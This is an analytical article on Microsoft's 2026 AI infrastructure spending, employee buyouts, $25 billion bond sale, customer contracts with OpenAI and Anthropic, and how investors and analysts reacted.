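Some of Microsoft's rivals already spend more on equipment than their businesses bring in. Alphabet burned $9.07 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Reuters report *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Saeed Azhar, 2026). Meta had just reported its first negative free cash flow in more than a decade. It had also raised its capex forecast for the year to as much as $145 billion, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Investors sold shares of both companies.

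Microsoft's free cash flow in the September quarter was more than 25% lower than a year earlier, but analysts had expected worse. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) calls the result a "big cash flow beat" and describes a widening financial divide among the largest AI spenders.

Job cuts at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta don't seem to follow cash shortages closely. If AI spending forced companies to cut staff by draining their cash, Alphabet and Meta should be cutting a larger share of their staff than Microsoft. Meta is, with about a tenth of its staff leaving, but Alphabet offered buyouts only to selected employees in June, even though its cash position is weaker than Microsoft's. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and managers may cut jobs well before the cash runs out.

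Microsoft faces more pressure on its margins than on its cash. Its cloud business kept 66% of revenue after direct costs in the September quarter, and AlphaSense reports that Hood expects about 65% in the December quarter. That percentage is falling mainly because lower-margin Azure makes up more of the sales, but gross profit in dollars rose 20% in the part of the company that includes the cloud.

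**A company with growing profit can easily afford a lower margin, but its investors may not like it.** Microsoft would have no trouble paying its bills if its operating margin fell from 50% to 45%, but it would miss Hood's forecast of a drop of less than a point in fiscal 2027. Any pressure to save on staff is therefore more likely to come from that forecast than from a lack of money.

### Why Microsoft borrowed $25 billion

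On October 29, the day after its results and three days after the buyout offer, Microsoft sold bonds in the United States for the first time since 2017. Radar Digital's *Microsoft issues US$ 25 billion in bonds after exit offer* (2026) mentions both events in its headline, but the buyouts would save too little to be a comparable source of money. At $0.75 billion a year, they would take 33 years to save $25 billion.

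The bonds are senior unsecured notes, according to dpa-AFX's *Microsoft Prices $25 Bln Of Senior Unsecured Notes Offering* (2026). "Unsecured" means that Microsoft did not pledge particular assets to the lenders, and "senior" means that they rank ahead of holders of more junior debt if the company fails. Microsoft sold the notes in ten parts, due in two to 40 years. *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) gives the terms for three of the parts.

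| Repayment due in | Interest rate | Premium over US government bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.20% | 0.45 percentage points |
| 10 years | 5.55% | 0.65 percentage points |
| 30 years | 6.25% | 0.95 percentage points |

Most of each rate is what the US government itself would pay to borrow, which is why the rates look high even for such a strong company. The rest is a premium that lenders charge for the extra risk of lending to Microsoft instead. For the ten-year bonds, this premium was lower than in January 2017, when Microsoft paid 0.85 percentage points more than the government.

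Microsoft holds the highest credit rating, AAA, from both Moody's and S&P Global. Johnson & Johnson is the only other public US company that does, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). Orders for the bonds exceeded $100 billion, more than four times the amount on sale, according to Söderlund's *Storslam för Microsoft* (2026). Investors often order more of a popular bond than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order, so real demand was probably lower, though it was still far more than Microsoft needed.

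A company with positive free cash flow can have good reasons to borrow. On the October 28 call, Hood said Microsoft would seek additional funding "when we believe it is attractive to do so". Saeed Azhar reports that she cited the need to preserve cash flow and financial flexibility. Capex is about to rise, and without borrowing, Microsoft would have to meet the increase from its surplus, its savings or lower payments to shareholders. It also makes sense to pay for a building that will last 25 years with debt the company can repay over decades. Microsoft also has to repay $4 billion of its 2017 bonds in February.

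InternetUA, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft will use the $25 billion from its bond sale for general corporate purposes, including capital expenditures. The sale therefore has a stated connection to the data centers, which the buyouts lack. General corporate purposes can cover almost anything, but the sale could still provide much more money for construction than the buyouts could. The $25 billion would pay for about seven weeks of capital expenditures at the September quarter's rate.

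Interest on $25 billion of debt comes to about $1.4 billion a year at the ten-year rate of 5.55%. That is almost twice the $0.75 billion that Microsoft might save on the pay of 3,000 volunteers, before subtracting the cost of severance and replacements. But it is less than 1% of Microsoft's operating income at its current yearly rate, so the company can easily afford it. Borrowing also lets Microsoft raise cash without the interest reducing its operating margin, which Hood has forecast, because companies subtract interest after calculating operating income.

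### Signs of caution among lenders

Some details of the sale were less favorable to Microsoft. Its existing bonds from 2017, due in 2057, were trading at a premium of 0.74 percentage points over government bonds, about 0.15 points more than at the start of October. The new 30-year bonds paid a premium of 0.95 points, and their price fell slightly the next morning, after poorly received updates from Amazon and Intel. For the 40-year bonds, the banks running the sale first suggested a premium of up to 1.35 points. InternetUA notes that this matched similar bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, which have lower credit ratings, so at first Microsoft's AAA rating seemed to do little to reduce the interest on its longest debt.

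The reason may have more to do with the industry than with Microsoft. Atkins counts $182.0 billion of senior notes that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have sold in US markets in 2026, up from $93.3 billion in 2025 and less than $17 billion in 2024. Investors who already own a lot of debt from companies that build data centers may want a higher return before they buy more.

Investors see some borrowers as riskier than others. A credit default swap works like insurance against a company failing to repay its debt, and its price rises when investors consider failure more likely. InternetUA gives a yearly price of 1.16% of the insured amount for Meta and about 2.75% for Oracle, so insuring $10 million of debt for a year would cost $116,000 for Meta and about $275,000 for Oracle. These prices suggest that investors have real concern about Oracle but don't expect either company to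 default soon.

Lenders and shareholders also want different things. Lenders get their money back as long as Microsoft stays solvent, even if half the new data centers are wasted, while shareholders need the data centers to earn more than they cost. The rush to buy the bonds is therefore good evidence that Microsoft can pay its debts but very weak evidence that its spending is wise.

### The contracts behind the spending

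The case for the spending is based on demand, above all the $677 billion of future revenue that Microsoft had under contract at the end of September. Microsoft can't earn much of that money without more data centers, so part of its capital spending goes toward filling orders it has already taken. If it slowed construction sharply to save cash, it might fail to deliver what customers have signed for.

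Microsoft expects to record about 30% of the total, or roughly $200 billion, over the next 12 months, and the rest later. AlphaSense reports that the 12-month portion grew 29% in a year, while the total grew 73%. The total was $1 billion lower than at the end of June, so the 73% growth came before then, though one flat quarter is no reason for alarm. New commercial bookings fell 12% from a year earlier, mainly because unusually large Azure commitments had raised the earlier figure.

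Much of that jump came from OpenAI. In July, Hood said that contracted revenue had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. Those figures are enough to work out a minimum for OpenAI's share. Growth of 84% implies a total of about $368 billion a year earlier. Call OpenAI's part of that earlier total *x*, in billions of dollars. Contracts with everyone else have since grown by 25%, and OpenAI accounts for the rest:

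OpenAI's contracts in June 2026 = 678 − 1.25 × (368 − *x*) = 218 + 1.25*x*

Since *x* can't be negative, OpenAI accounted for at least $218 billion, or 32% of the total, and the true share is probably higher. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) reports that "around $45 billion" of $625 billion was tied to OpenAI in January. That figure is too low to fit the growth rates and appears to be a mistake for 45%, which would be about $281 billion.

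Hood said in July that nearly 90% of the cloud business's fiscal 2026 revenue, which was over $214 billion, came from customers other than "frontier model companies", the developers of the most advanced AI models. These other customers also accounted for all the growth in contracted revenue between March and June. But OpenAI alone accounts for about a third or more of contracted future revenue, so Microsoft's dependence on AI developers is likely to grow as those contracts turn into revenue.

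Anthropic, another large customer, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, according to Herrera, who cites the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public offering. That averages about $6.8 billion a year, or 5% of Azure's revenue at its current rate. The amount probably overlaps with the $677 billion, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

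Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computing power. This protects Microsoft if Anthropic needs less than it expected, but not if Anthropic runs out of money. Anthropic also makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to similar customers, so a slump in demand for AI would probably hurt them at the same time.

### What could happen if a large AI customer failed to pay

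Microsoft would still have the buildings and chips if OpenAI couldn't honor its contracts. In July, Hood described Azure's infrastructure as "pretty fungible", meaning it can run many different models for different customers. Microsoft currently has more demand than it can serve, so other customers would probably take over the capacity quickly.

OpenAI is most likely to miss payments when the whole AI market is weak. Other customers would then be scarce and prices lower, but Microsoft would still have to record depreciation on its installed servers and pay rent on its leased data centers. Its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would also lose value at the same time as it lost the revenue. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in the June quarter, as that company's valuation rose from $350 billion to $900 billion.

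Analysts disagree about whether Microsoft's close relationship with OpenAI is a risk or a strength. SiliconANGLE reports that Deutsche Bank analysts warned in July of "concentration risk" from the relationship and from the rise of open-source models. Moody's affirmed Microsoft's top rating a month later and, as Atkins reports, named the same relationship as one reason the company is well placed to profit from AI. Moody's expects Microsoft's revenue to grow 18% to 19% a year, reaching about $466 billion in fiscal 2028. Both judgments are reasonable, because OpenAI's contracts bring growth as long as OpenAI can pay for them. Moody's also rates only the chance that lenders will be repaid, which is a narrower concern than shareholders have.

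As of October 2026, Microsoft does not have to cut jobs to pay for AI, but that could change if the demand it is building for doesn't appear. Revenue would suffer while depreciation continued, and pay is one of the costs the company could still cut. Such a slump would put far more pressure on staff costs than anything in Microsoft's 2026 accounts.

### How the shares moved in April, July and October

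The table lists Microsoft's staff reductions alongside its financial news and share-price reactions. Microsoft publishes its results during after-hours trading, which takes place after the main market closes.

| Date in 2026 | Staff news | Financial news | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 29 | Hood forecasts a smaller workforce | Capex forecast of $190 billion | Investors disappointed |
| July 29 | 4,800 job cuts three weeks earlier | Azure up 43%, capex forecast of $175 billion | Up 9% after hours |
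| October 26 | Voluntary Exit Offer | None | Up about 1% |
| October 28 | None | Azure up 48%, capex forecast of $170 billion | Up 2.5% to 4% after hours |
| October 29 | None | Bond sale | Down about 1.2% in the afternoon |

In April, Microsoft's capex forecast was about $35 billion above what analysts had expected, and SiliconANGLE's headline described investors as disappointed. Hood forecast a smaller workforce on the same call, but the prospect of a smaller payroll evidently did not make up for the rest of the outlook, which suggests that staff costs were not investors' main concern.

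By late July, Microsoft's shares had fallen 19% since the start of the year, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had gained around 7%. Besides overspending, SiliconANGLE reports, investors worried that AI agents would disrupt the software business, a fear that had pulled down software stocks in general.

The July results then beat forecasts, with earnings of $4.74 per share against an expected $4.24. Without 27 cents of unusual items, earnings would have been $4.47. SiliconANGLE suggests that investors were also relieved that Hood, unlike some rivals, did not raise her spending plans. The lower capex forecast may have helped too, although it came from an accounting change, not a decision to build less.

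Microsoft beat forecasts again in October. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Azure revenue of $33.17 billion, compared with the $32.32 billion analysts had expected. Wheatley puts the after-hours gain in the shares at about 4% and Herrera at around 2.5%, probably because they checked at different times. But by the following afternoon the shares were down about 1.2%, Saeed Azhar reported.

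### Why the share price can't show the effect of the buyouts

Microsoft's share price rose about 1% on October 26, the only movement that might reflect what investors thought of the buyout offer. The expected savings are too small to have caused the rise, so it is not good evidence that investors approved.

Microsoft earned $36.4 billion in the September quarter excluding the effects of OpenAI, or about $146 billion at a yearly rate. If 3,000 people accept the buyout offer and Microsoft saves $0.75 billion a year on their pay, profit after 20% tax would rise by $0.6 billion, or 0.4%. If the savings are only $0.4 billion, because Microsoft replaces some volunteers and others would have left anyway, profit would rise by 0.2%. If investors valued the savings like any other profit and expected them to last, the offer would justify a 0.2% to 0.4% rise in the share price.

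An effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from the stock's ordinary daily movements. Microsoft's shares fell about 1.2% on October 29 without any new information about the buyouts. To isolate the offer's effect, an analyst would at least have to subtract the October 26 movements of the whole market and of other large technology companies. Even then, some investors were probably trading because Microsoft was about to report its results.

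Investors may also have treated the offer as a signal. Some could have taken it to mean that Microsoft would be stricter about costs in general, which would be worth more than the savings from 3,000 departures. Others could have taken it as a warning that managers expected slower growth. These interpretations would move the share price in opposite directions, and the price shows only their combined effect. Because Hood had forecast in April that the workforce would shrink, the price might already have reflected some of the effect six months before the offer.

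By the same arithmetic, all of Microsoft's 2026 cuts, roughly 11,000 departures, could save about $2.8 billion a year. That would add 1.5% to profit after tax if Microsoft refilled none of the jobs. A gain of that size is enough for shareholders to notice, but the cuts came in stages over six months, alongside three sets of results, so there is no single day on which to look for their reaction.

### What analysts say about the spending and the buyouts

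Analysts have said much more about Microsoft's AI spending than about its staff. Six of them asked questions on the July call, three weeks after Microsoft announced 4,800 job cuts, and none mentioned the cuts or the size of the workforce. They asked about AI models, Azure's growth, overbuilding, Copilot, security and the return on capital spending. Microsoft allowed each analyst only one question, so the omission suggests that they had more important things to ask, but not necessarily that they thought the job cuts were irrelevant.

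| Analyst | Judgment or question | Does it address the buyouts? |
|---|---|---|
| KeyBanc | The exit offer is part of an effort to preserve margins as infrastructure costs rise | Yes |
| Azeem Azhar | Microsoft does not need to cut staff to pay for data centers | Yes |
| Brent Thill, Jefferies | How can Microsoft sustain an operating margin near 50%? | No, but staff costs affect the answer |
| Mark Moerdler, Bernstein | How would Microsoft protect itself if the industry overbuilds? | No, only the spending |
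| Gabriela Borges, Goldman Sachs | How does the return on capex compare with a year ago? | No, only the spending |
| Rebecca Wettemann, Valoir | AI investments still have to show a real return | No, only the spending |
| Deutsche Bank | Microsoft depends heavily on OpenAI | No, only its customers |

KeyBanc comes closest to the view that investors should welcome restraint on staff costs, since it connects the buyout offer to profit margins. But the bank explains the offer without endorsing it, and its explanation could hold even if the savings are small, because Microsoft could be trying to preserve its margin through many small measures, including this one.

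Azeem Azhar, an independent writer, notes that Microsoft's profit margins are the highest in its history. A company with such margins doesn't have to let people go to pay its suppliers. But Azhar does not call the buyouts trivial, and the view that they are financially minor is based more on the size of the savings than on any analyst's judgment.

Moerdler told Hood in July that sentiment around AI was "incredibly volatile", with investors worried about both an oversupply of computing power and rising component prices. Hood answered that Microsoft could slow its purchases of chips if demand weakened. Nadella brought up a book about 1873, the year a financial panic ended a boom in American railroad building. He accepted there would be ups and downs but said "the secular shift is clear", meaning he expects AI to keep growing over the long run.

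Borges asked Hood how the return on new capital spending compared with a year earlier. Hood replied that she still calculated it the same way and had become more confident, citing a growing market and several ways to run the equipment more efficiently. She did not give a rate of return, and investors can't check from a chief financial officer's confidence whether $170 billion a year is well spent.

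Wettemann thought the July results had calmed the fear that Microsoft's spending was outpacing the growth of Azure and Copilot. But she said "we still need to see real ROI" (return on investment) from AI, both for Microsoft and for its customers. Some customers had wasted money on early AI experiments and now hesitated to put AI into regular use unless they were sure it would work. Their hesitation matters because customers' spending ultimately has to pay for the data centers.

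Investors look for that return partly in Copilot, and Herrera reports that they have been anxious about it since its slow start. Paid seats rose from 20 million to 30 million in the June quarter, but Nadella gave no new seat count in October. He reported instead that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in three months. That growth is encouraging, but it is less useful to investors than the number of paid seats.

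Thill's questions are the most relevant to staffing, even though he didn't ask about it. Barchart's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Microsoft’s Q1 Earnings Call* reports that in the spring he raised AI's effect on margins and the industry's skepticism about AI. His October question about the operating margin came two days after the exit offer. An analyst who keeps asking about the margin gives managers a reason to hold down every cost that affects it, including pay.
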